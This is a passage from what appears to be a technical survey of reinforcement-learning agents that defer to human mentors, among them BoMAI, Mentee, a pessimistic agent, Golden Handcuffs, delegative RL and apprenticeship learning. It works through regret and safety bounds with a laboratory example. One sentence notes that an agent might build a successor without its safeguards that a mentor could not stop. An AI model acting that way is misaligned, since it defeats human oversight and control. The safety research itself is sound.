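Suppose the designer bases the list of environments on records from an old incubator, and the list contains two models with equal weights. The standard procedure succeeds with probability 0.4 in model A and 0.3 in model B, and the new procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 in both. The laboratory has since bought a better incubator, in which the standard procedure succeeds with probability 0.7 and the new one still 0.5. A successful batch earns 1 and a failed one 0. The technician always uses the standard procedure,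 and BoMAI knows this.

Both models favour the new procedure, so BoMAI uses it whenever it acts on its own and earns 0.5 a day, compared with the technician's 0.7. Days with the technician provide evidence about the standard procedure, but Bayes' rule can only move weight between models A and B. After 100 such days with 70 successes, A has over five million times the weight of B, even though the chance of 70 or more successes under A is less than one in ten million. BoMAI then expects to learn almost nothing more from her, so handovers die out and the shortfall settles at 0.2 a day.

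The true environment has zero weight here, so the bound on handovers no longer applies, and BoMAI's prediction for the technician's policy stays at 0.4 instead of approaching 0.7. But its handover probability still goes to zero and its predictions for its own actions are exactly right, so checking only these two signs of success would not reveal the error.

Leaving out the mentor's policy can do just as much harm. Suppose the laboratory is tolerant, BoMAI gives the fragile laboratory a weight of 0.6, and the technician earns 0.9 a day with the new procedure. The true environment is on the list, but the only mentor policy listed is one that always uses the standard procedure. BoMAI therefore expects to learn nothing from watching the technician and never hands over control. It uses the standard procedure, which provides no evidence about the laboratory, and earns 0.2 a day less than she would.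 A single day with the technician in control would have exposed the mistake.

### Mentee plans without episodes

BoMAI ignores everything after the current episode. Mentee, the agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, has no episodes. Cohen and colleagues designed it to discount future rewards and plan with the full mixture of world-models instead of the most probable one.

The theorem requires a bounded effective horizon, meaning that the horizon for any given share of the weight must stay below a fixed limit as the agent ages. Ordinary discounting satisfies this. If the reward on day t instead had weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the horizon for a 5 per cent share would be 19 times the agent's age, or 1,900 days on day 100. Mentee would have to watch the mentor for longer and longer to judge her policy.

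Mentee decides every day whether to hand over. This creates a difficulty, because it may learn little from a three-day plan if the mentor is in charge only on the first day. The probability of handing over is therefore a sum over runs of every length m and over every k from 0 to m − 1:

p = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × IG(m, k)}

Here IG(m, k) is the information Mentee expected, k days ago, to gain from m days with the mentor. If a three-day run looks informative on Monday, it raises the probability of a handover on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The factors 1/(m²(m + 1)) sum to 1 over all m and k, so p never exceeds 1.

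The proof follows the same steps as for BoMAI, but Mentee has to choose the mentor separately on each day of a run. If an m-day run keeps its term in the sum (including the factor in front) above some ε, Mentee hands over all m days with probability at least εᵐ. This may be tiny, but if it kept happening, Mentee would gain more information than its finite prior entropy allows. The argument limits the sum of the (m + 1)th powers of these terms, where BoMAI's proof limited the sum of squares. The handover probability again goes to zero, and

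lim inf (t → ∞) of [ V(πᴹ, μ, h₍<t₎) − V(πʰ, μ, h₍<t₎) ] ≥ 0, with probability 1

where πᴹ is Mentee's policy, t counts single steps and V is the normalized discounted value.

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed the mentor while letting the mentor act on about 6.7 per cent of steps. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps.

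A mentor who wanders at random is easy to beat, and the experiment did not test how much Mentee depends on its prior including the mentor's policy. Mentee's list of candidate policies contained every policy that chooses at random from a fixed set of directions on each square, including this mentor's. The paper also acknowledges that Mentee as a whole has no safety guarantee. A trustworthy mentor keeps Mentee's exploration safe, but Mentee could still destroy itself while following its own policy if its world-models generalize badly.

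### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that addresses this remaining danger. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and keeps the fewest top-ranked models whose total weight exceeds β, a parameter between 0 and 1. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

Suppose an old culture medium yields 0.7 a day. A new medium either yields 0.9 a day or kills the cells, after which the laboratory can never yield more than 0.1 a day. The table shows which medium each agent uses when it acts for itself.

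| Weight on "harmless" | BoMAI | Mentee | Pessimistic agent, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | New | Old | Old |
| 0.80 | New | New | Old |
| 0.96 | New | New | New |

BoMAI considers only the more probable case. Mentee averages both cases and switches once the weight on "harmless" exceeds 0.75. The pessimistic agent keeps the old medium until the weight on "harmful" falls below 0.05.

To decide whether to hand over to the mentor, the pessimistic agent draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their posterior weights. It calculates X, the value of that mentor policy in that world-model, and Y, the worst-case value of its own policy. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It hands over if X > Y + Z, or if Y is zero, which means every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

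In the second row of the table, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the technician using the new medium. The probability that it draws both that policy and the harmless case is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. X is then 0.9 and Y is 0.7, so the agent hands over if Z is below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.1. No other draw leads to a handover, so the overall probability of a handover is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

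Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic policy's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, in the same lim inf sense, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor goes to zero. They assume prior support for both the environment and the mentor, but not finite entropy, because the handover rule doesn't use information gain. They also assume that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, so that the case Y = 0 arises only finitely often.

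Pessimism doesn't permanently hold the agent below the mentor's level, because all the models it keeps eventually predict the results of its own behaviour correctly. The worst-case value of its policy therefore approaches the true value.

Suppose the mentor remained better by a fixed margin. The agent would keep handing control to the mentor with at least some fixed probability, and would learn what the mentor achieves over one day, then two, then any number of days. The mentor's remaining advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting would eventually make it smaller than the fixed margin. With γ = 0.9, rewards from the 35th day onwards can contribute at most 0.9³⁴ ≈ 0.028 to the value.

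Pessimism also gives a guarantee about events that have never happened before. Suppose E is the event that the agent lets the freezer with the cell stocks thaw. Let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its life. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish μ_E from the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to keep μ_E among its models, any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or hands over to the mentor. The argument is a mirror image of the one that forces asymptotically optimal agents to try everything, where the imagined environment gave a reward of 1 forever.

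The designer doesn't need to describe E or even think of it, as long as a program could recognize it within the time and memory allowed for the agent's world-models. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w(μ_E) is 0.001, a probability of 99 per cent requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise the weight of the true environment and therefore of μ_E. The mentor can also still thaw the freezer, and after that the guarantee doesn't prevent the agent from letting it happen again.

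### What the theorems leave open

None of these performance theorems bounds the time an agent will take to match the human. BoMAI would satisfy its theorem even if it earned nothing for a million weeks, as long as it matched the technician from then on. A review after one year could therefore neither confirm nor refute the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds but knew of none for performance in general environments, where traps make regret bounds impossible.

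The performance theorems also do not rule out early damage, because they use the takeover comparison. If the new medium in the table is harmful, BoMAI kills the cells the first time it acts on its own, even though its prior gave that outcome a probability of 0.4, and it can still satisfy the theorem afterwards. Of the three agents, only the pessimistic one has a guarantee that covers its first day, and that guarantee is about unprecedented events rather than reward.

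The general theorems also don't show that an agent will exceed the human, since an agent that equals the mentor forever satisfies all of them. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI's reward to be "vastly superhuman", but they present this as speculation. They suspect that people learn far less from their observations than they could. If the operator supplied enough data about cancer, for example, BoMAI could predict the effects of treatments and propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was poor at studying cancer. Exceeding the mentor is more plausible when the operator provides the relevant data than when the agent has to obtain it by experiment. In the earlier example, BoMAI gave up on the better procedure after one dead batch, and it could not have corrected that mistake by reasoning about the standard procedure's results.

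Cohen and Hutter make a similar informal argument for the pessimistic agent. They ask how often people overlook patterns that their observations make 99 per cent certain, and hesitantly answer "very often". This answer is important because, as they acknowledge, a program that simply imitates the mentor could also be expected to reach her level while asking her for help less and less. Their agent's advantage over imitation is that it might outperform some mentors.

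The agent provably outperforms the mentor in one toy case. The mentor tosses a fair coin each step to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5, so she averages 0.75. In the limit, the agent's value must be at least 0.75 at every step, including the steps just before it chooses tails. With γ = 0.9, a policy that alternates between tails and heads has a value of only 0.737 at those steps, so the agent has to choose heads more than half the time. For this discount factor, the proof guarantees heads on at least 51 per cent of steps in the long run, for an average reward of about 0.755, compared with 1 for always choosing heads.

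## How fast the agent catches up and how often it asks the human

The head of the laboratory can't tell from a guarantee about the limit how many batches she will lose before the program catches up with the technician, or how long the technician has to stay available. She needs bounds on both the program's losses and its requests for help, and these bounds must hold after a finite number of steps.

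### Regret against the mentor

Suppose the technician and the program each run an identical laboratory for T days, starting from the same state. The program's regret against the mentor is

R(T) = E[technician's total reward] − E[program's total reward]

Regret is sublinear if the average daily loss, R(T)/T, goes to zero. For example, a regret of T^(2/3) is 100 after 1,000 days and 10,000 after a million days, so the average loss falls from 0.1 a day to 0.01. A sublinear bound rules out falling into traps that the technician would have avoided, because the loss from such a trap grows in proportion to T. Some theorems instead use the sum of the shortfalls from the takeover comparison, which hardly penalizes these traps.

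An agent that always lets the mentor act has no regret, so a useful theorem also limits how many steps the mentor takes. The constant in a regret bound matters too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T in T steps, so a bound of c × T^(2/3) is uninformative until T exceeds c³. That threshold is 125 steps for c = 5 and a billion steps for c = 1,000.

### How Golden Handcuffs works

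Ebtekar and Cohen prove finite-time bounds for an agent they call Golden Handcuffs. Its rewards in the true environment lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where the designer chooses L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from an untried plan and estimates that it could lose a great deal.

Suppose a standard procedure yields a reward of 0.7 a day, while a new one yields 0.9 a day but may instead bring the lowest possible reward forever. If the lowest reward is 0, a Bayes-optimal agent that must choose one permanently chooses the new procedure whenever the probability of disaster is below 22 per cent. If the lowest reward is −10 (L = 10), the probability must be below 1.8 per cent.

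The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy for this widened prior, except that either of two triggers can put a mentor in charge.

1. If the agent's estimate of the best achievable value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor acts for one step. This is the safety trigger.
2. On any step t when no mentor is in charge, the agent starts an exploratory run with probability t^(−1/3). It draws a mentor at random, who then acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

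With γ = 0.9, an exploratory run that starts at step 1,000,000 lasts about 23 steps, and the chance of starting one there is 1 per cent. Multiplying the run length by the chance of starting at each step, then adding up the results, gives an upper limit on the time spent in exploratory runs. The limit is about 31 per cent of the first million steps and 4.8 per cent of the first billion. At one step a day, a million steps take 2,700 years. At the end of the first year, the technician would still be in charge on roughly three days in five.

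The safety trigger adds a limited number of steps over the agent's whole life. If w is the prior weight of the true environment, the expected number is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

The universal prior in Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem gives an environment with a 100-bit description, about twelve characters of text, a weight of 2^(−100). For L = 10 and γ = 0.9, that weight gives a limit of about 6,900 steps.

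### The capability theorem

The capability theorem assumes prior support and no negative rewards in the true environment. At each history the agent reaches, the theorem compares the agent with the best mentor among those the agent draws with probability at least q. The expected sum of the agent's squared shortfalls over T steps is at most the sum of five terms.

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
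| T^(2/3) ln T / (4(1 − γ)) | Steps in exploratory runs, each counted as a full shortfall of 1 |
| 12(L + 1)² T^(1/3) / (1 − γ)² | Later exploratory runs that interrupt the agent's own plan |
| 8L(L + 1)² ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)³ | Interruptions by the safety trigger |
| 4(L + 2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w) / q² | Errors in the agent's predictions |
| 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3) | Rewards that come after an exploratory run has ended |

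The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off. Exploration takes time, but without it the agent can't learn what the mentors would achieve. If exploratory runs began with probability t^(−a), the time spent on them would grow roughly as T^(1−a) and the bound on prediction errors as T^(2a). The two rates are equal when a is 1/3, which makes both of them T^(2/3).

Ebtekar and Cohen also bound the number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than a fixed margin. For any positive ε, this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The theorem covers this count and the sum of squared shortfalls. They describe the result as regret of that order, but the plain sum of shortfalls can be larger. For example, ten thousand shortfalls of 0.01 sum to 100, while their squares sum to 1. The bound on the squares implies only that the plain sum grows no faster than about T^(5/6), which is still sublinear.

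The prediction term takes very long to become informative. With L = 10, a single mentor (so q = 1) and w = 2^(−100), it equals

4 × 12² × 69.3 × T^(2/3) ≈ 39,900 × T^(2/3)

A squared shortfall can't exceed 1, so this term is uninformative until T exceeds 39,900³, about 6 × 10¹³ steps. An agent that takes a thousand steps a second would need about 2,000 years to reach that point. Guaranteeing an average squared shortfall of 0.01 takes a million times as many steps. These are upper limits, and the agent may catch up much sooner, but the head of the laboratory can't learn from the theorem whether it will.

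Golden Handcuffs still improves on the pessimistic agent of the previous section, whose performance theorem gives no rate. But the Golden Handcuffs theorem also uses the takeover comparison, so a separate theorem is needed to guarantee protection against early damage.

### The safety theorem

The safety theorem covers every event that a computer program can recognize from the history. Let E be such an event, for example that the agent has just switched off the freezer with the cell stocks, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes it. If

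L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, then the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has caused it.

The argument resembles the one for the pessimistic agent, but here the imagined environments give −L forever once E has happened. Until then, they keep a share of the weight that depends on how simple E is. If this share is 0.001, the agent's value just after switching off the freezer is at most 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × L. With L = 10, this limit is 0.989, so the agent could still switch off the freezer. With L = 1,999, the limit is −1, which is low enough to activate the safety trigger. The agent's own policy acts only while its value is above −1, and it always picks an action that preserves this value, so it never switches off the freezer.

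This guarantee holds with certainty, whereas the pessimistic agent's holds only with high probability. The required L also doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. Some protection remains even after a mentor has caused the event. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy can't be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences.

### What safety costs

The required L doubles with every additional bit in the description of the event. Fifty bits are about six characters of text, very little for describing a freezer failure in terms of sensor readings. Yet a description that short requires L = 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, even if we ignore C.

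The prediction term in the capability theorem grows with the square of L. The number of steps before the term becomes informative grows with the sixth power of L, so each additional bit multiplies that number by about 64.

| | L = 10 | L = 2⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the prediction term is informative | 6 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Limit on expected steps under the safety trigger | 6,900 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

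The exploration schedule doesn't contain L, so the 31 per cent limit on exploratory runs in the first million steps still holds. But the safety trigger can now keep a mentor in charge for the rest of the time.

A looser bound doesn't prove that the agent really is slower, but the safety theorem itself shows that part of the delay is real. It also applies to trivial events, such as the event that someone has taken another action. In its general form, the theorem allows the agent's own policy to cause the nth occurrence of an event E only if

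n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

Suppose the designer sets L to 2^(50 + C), to protect against events of 50 bits, and a program of ten bits can detect that someone has taken another action. The right-hand side is then 2⁴⁰, and the left-hand side doesn't reach it until n is about 1.2 billion. A mentor would have to choose every action before that, which would take 38 years at one action a second.

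The same caution can keep the agent at the mentors' level permanently. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novel events from bad ones, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. It may also be unable to achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance.

Suppose no technician in the two-cell-line example would ever replace the old line. An L large enough to stop the program from making a fatal replacement would also stop it from making a profitable one, because the action is the same in both cases.

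If short programs describe all the mentors' policies, a sufficiently large L confines the agent to actions that at least one mentor might take. The agent can still outperform the mentors by choosing more wisely among those actions. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors if formal verification can establish their safety. They expect that designers will need experiments to find out whether any value of L acceptably balances performance and safety in real tasks.

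No computer can run the agent exactly, and the same is true of AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy proves a finite-time bound on the agent's regret against the optimal policy followed from the start, so any loss from entering a trap counts in full. The optimal policy does at least as well as any advisor, so the bound also limits regret against the advisor. The result requires much stronger assumptions than the Golden Handcuffs theorems.

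- The designer has a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each one describes both the environment and how the advisor acts in it.
- Each environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.
- In every state, the advisor takes only actions that preserve the long-run value, and takes an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

The agent divides time into intervals and, in each one, acts on a hypothesis chosen by Thompson sampling. Before taking an action, it delegates to the advisor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation. It also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

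Suppose the program gives equal weight to the hypotheses that the new cell line is good and that it is worthless. If the line is good, the technician replaces the old one with probability 0.2 on any day when she is in charge. If it is worthless, she never does. When the program draws the first hypothesis, its preferred action is to replace the old line, but she would never do this under the second hypothesis, so the program delegates to her. If she replaces the old line, the program can rule out the second hypothesis.

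If the technician leaves the old line alone, the weight on the good case falls. With a threshold of 0.05, the program discards that case after 14 such days and never asks again. If the new line is worthless, the program never kills the cells, whereas plain Thompson sampling had a 99.4 per cent chance of doing so within ten draws. If the new line is good, the technician has a 0.8¹⁴ chance, or about 4.4 per cent, of leaving the old line alone for all 14 days, and the program then misses the better line permanently.

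Kosoy states the bounds in terms of m = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Total regret grows at most as m^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows as m^(1/4), with a small probability of exceeding that. If m rises from 10⁴ to 10⁸, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth and the number of delegations increases tenfold. The designer has to fix γ beforehand because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

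Kosoy's regret bound also grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the bound would be uninformative until m exceeded 32 million, even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1 and mistakes outside traps caused no loss. The Golden Handcuffs bound depends on the true environment's prior weight only through its logarithm, so a weight of 2^(−100) contributes a factor of 69. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely hypotheses would contribute a factor of more than 2¹⁵⁰ to Kosoy's bound.

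### Asking for help in situations that never repeat

An agent could eventually ask for help in every state if there were finitely many. But a laboratory's sensors may never show exactly the same readings twice, so Plaut and colleagues let the agent apply a mentor's answer to similar situations. Their approach does not use a prior over environments.

In this model of catastrophe, each step has a payoff equal to the probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, since people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback is the mentor's answer when it asks.

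The key assumption is local generalization: taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption holds only if the description of the situations places the two spots far apart.

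Similarity alone does not make it safe for the agent to ask rarely. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose a million situations fall evenly across 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and takes about 450,000 wrong actions. With a similarity constant of 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of only 1 in 40,000. Yet the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

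The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of two possible actions. The class of rules that open a vent above some temperature has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule opens the vent at 36 degrees and leaves it closed at 38. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the class of vent rules doesn't meet.

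Their algorithm gives more weight to candidate policies that agree with the mentor's past answers, and uses these weights to propose an action. It then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if there isn't one. It also asks at random times to keep learning. For situations described by n numbers, over T steps and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret (the added risk of catastrophe) is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is at most T^(1 − 1/(4n+2)). With n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give an added risk of 1 per cent and questions on 10 per cent of steps.

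The added risk covers the entire run and shrinks when the designer plans for a longer one. For a billion steps, the rate is 0.1 per cent. A longer run allows stricter settings because the agent has more time to ask questions, even though it asks on a smaller share of the steps. However, the guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding a high-stakes application if no available mentor is almost always safe.

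An agent can avoid catastrophe without earning any reward, and the paper left open whether it could also earn nearly as much as the mentor in environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues answered this question a year later for Markov decision processes with infinitely many states. They measure regret from a starting state that the agent and mentor share, and the agent never returns to that state.

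The proof relies on the algorithm never seeing payoffs. Its behaviour would be the same for any payoff function, so the guarantee about catastrophe holds for all functions that satisfy local generalization. These include the probability that an action leads into any given group of states. If the agent stays close to the mentor on every such function, it must also reach similar states with similar probabilities. Regret, the total loss of reward, is then at most about T times the bound on catastrophe. With the later paper's settings, that bound is T^(−1/(2n+2)), so regret grows at most as T^(1 − 1/(2n+2)).

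The table compares the rates without constants.

| Result | Environment | Comparison | Loss | Steps with the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Handcuffs | Any computable environment | Best mentor, from the agent's history | T^(2/3) log T, for squared shortfalls | T^(2/3) log T |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | One of N finite Markov decision processes | Optimal policy, from the start | m^(3/4) | m^(1/4) |
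| Asking for help | Markov decision process with infinitely many states | Mentor, from the start | T^(1 − 1/(2n+2)) log T | T^(1 − 1/(2n+2)) |

The agent that asks for help becomes self-sufficient very slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, then by these rates the agent needs 10^(2n+2) steps before it asks on only a tenth of them. That is 10,000 steps if temperature is all that matters, but 10²² if the laboratory has ten relevant readings. The agent needs so many steps because it has to collect answers throughout a space that grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it records of the mentor's past decisions so that it asks fewer questions.

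They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. It also has to observe the full state, so hidden contamination in an incubator would violate its assumptions. And because it learns only what the mentor would do, it can't discover that a different action would get more reward.

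## Matching or beating demonstrators when the reward is unknown

An agent that never sees the reward can still outperform the person it learns from, provided it knows what the reward depends on. Suppose the head of the laboratory wants cultures to grow quickly and to be handled carefully, but can't say how much speed she would give up for more care. The program has records of the technician's work, without any rewards. At the end of the year, the head will judge the program and the technician by the same trade-off. Since the program can't know what that trade-off will be, a guarantee that it will match or beat the technician has to cover every reward function in a stated class.

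### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admit that they can drive competently but couldn't confidently write down a reward function for driving well. It is easier to list what such a function depends on, such as collisions, lanes and distances. They call these quantities features and give each one a value between 0 and 1 in every state. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

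R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The agent knows the features φ and how the environment responds to its actions, but not the weights w, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Learning from an expert in this way is called apprenticeship learning.

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature. With the normalizing factor (1 − γ), which Abbeel and Ng omit, they lie between 0 and 1. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, V(π) = w · μ(π). If the technician averages 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on care, any policy with the same two averages has the same value as hers, whatever the weights.

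An approximate match is also enough. If a program differs from the technician by 0.03 on speed and 0.04 on care, the distance between their feature expectations is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and their values differ by at most 0.05. The program therefore doesn't need to find the true weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives this as the reason for matching features instead.

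Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a collection of policies.

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy.
2. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin.
3. It finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the margin is negligible.

Suppose the program starts with an idle policy that scores 0 on both speed and care. It can also work fast, scoring 0.9 on speed and 0.4 on care, or cautiously, scoring 0.4 on speed and 0.9 on care. In the first round, equal weights give the technician the largest lead over the idle policy. The fast and cautious policies are equally good under these weights, and the program adds the fast one. The next weights are about −0.41 for speed and 0.91 for care, so the program adds the cautious policy and stops. The negative weight is a poor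 estimate of what the head of the laboratory wants, since nobody there dislikes speed, but it leads the program to a useful policy.

The algorithm then chooses the mixture of these policies whose averages come closest to the technician's. To run a mixture, the program draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. To match (0.5, 0.5), it works fast or cautiously with probability 5/13 each, and does nothing with probability 3/13. The idle policy serves only to lower the averages to the technician's level. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a person could inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, which could avoid this waste.

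"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that, with k features, 2k/e² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within e of the expert's normalized value with probability 1 − δ. For two features and e = δ = 0.05, that is about 7,000 demonstrations. The paper's driving experiment needed far fewer. One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program reproduced every style, including one whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the researcher spent about 12 per cent of the time in collisions, and the program about 13 per cent.

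### Beating the expert under every weighting

A program that matches an expert's features is almost as good as the expert but also almost as bad, as Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out. They avoid the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows which direction is good for each feature. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1. The program looks for the mixture of policies ψ with the largest guaranteed lead over the expert E:

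v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(E) ]

Working fast puts the program 0.4 ahead of the technician if only speed counts, but 0.1 behind if only care counts. Working cautiously does the reverse. An even mixture of the two scores 0.65 on both features, so it leads by 0.15 in either case. Every other weighting is an average of these two cases, so the lead is 0.15 whatever the weights are. No other mixture guarantees as large a lead. For example, using the fast policy with probability 0.6 would score 0.7 on speed and 0.6 on care, so the lead would be only 0.1 if only care counts.

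The technician's record still affects the result. If she scored 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on care, the best mixture would use the fast policy with probability 0.9 and score (0.85, 0.45), again 0.15 above her on both features. The program would improve on her while keeping her emphasis on speed. Syed and Schapire also describe a version without an expert, which maximizes the worst-case value itself and would again choose the even mixture.

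The formula describes a game in which the program picks a mixture and an opponent picks the weights that minimize the program's lead over the expert. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the result is the same if the opponent chooses first. The program could then choose the optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well under them as the expert's policy. The guaranteed lead v* is therefore never negative, and is positive when some mixture beats the expert on every feature.

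To find the mixture, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert's, and repeats. The final mixture gives every computed policy the same probability. The mixture's value is at least the expert's plus v*, minus an error that shrinks with more rounds and more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With 100 features and the same tolerances as before, their formula gives about 60,000 demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng's gives about 660,000. But Syed and Schapire believe that their better analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

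They compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Max-min | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Max-min | Medium | 0 | 0 |

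The fast expert already drove at the highest possible speed, so no program could beat it if only speed counted, and v* was therefore 0. The max-min program still halved the collisions, which was more than the theorem promised. The bad expert was trying to hit cars and leave the road. The max-min program did terribly by that driver's own standards, but those standards require negative weights, which the class of rewards excludes.

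The guaranteed lead depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who doesn't know whether speed is good can include both speed and its negative. If all the weight falls on the negative of speed, the even mixture is 0.15 behind the technician. Including the negative of every feature reduces v* to zero, and Syed and Schapire's algorithm then only mimics the expert.

The class of rewards also has to be bounded. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers an expert's behaviour in one environment and looks for a good policy in another, where actions have different effects. Suppose the class contains every reward function, at any scale, that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Then for any policy, some reward function in the class makes its loss as large as we like. Every policy therefore has an infinite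 worst-case loss, so we can't use that criterion to choose between them.

### Averaging over a prior on rewards

The max-min comparison ignores how plausible each weighting is. In Marklund and colleagues' setup, the designer has a prior over reward functions, and a program could use one here too. Suppose the weight on speed is 0.9 with probability 0.8, and 0.1 with probability 0.2. The table gives each policy's lead over the technician who scores (0.5, 0.5).

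| Policy | Speed weight 0.9 | Speed weight 0.1 | Average over the prior | Worst fifth of the prior | Worst case over all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Cautious | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Even mixture | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A program that maximizes the average chooses the fast policy and has a one in five chance of doing worse than the technician by the head's standards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) presents a method that updates the prior using the demonstrations, then balances the overall average against the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. One version applies this to the program's lead over the demonstrator. In the example, a program that considers only the worst fifth chooses the even mixture.

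*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that such a program can imitate the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the reward and depart from her where it is confident. It may then outperform her, but its confidence depends on the prior and on a model of how she makes mistakes.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the expert usually chooses better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If a technician picks a procedure worth 0.8 three days in four and one worth 0.6 on the fourth, she averages 0.75. A program that infers which procedure is better can get 0.8 every day by always choosing it. But if she has a good reason to switch on the fourth day and the model treats the switch as a mistake, the program infers the wrong rewards.

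### Outperforming most of the demonstrators

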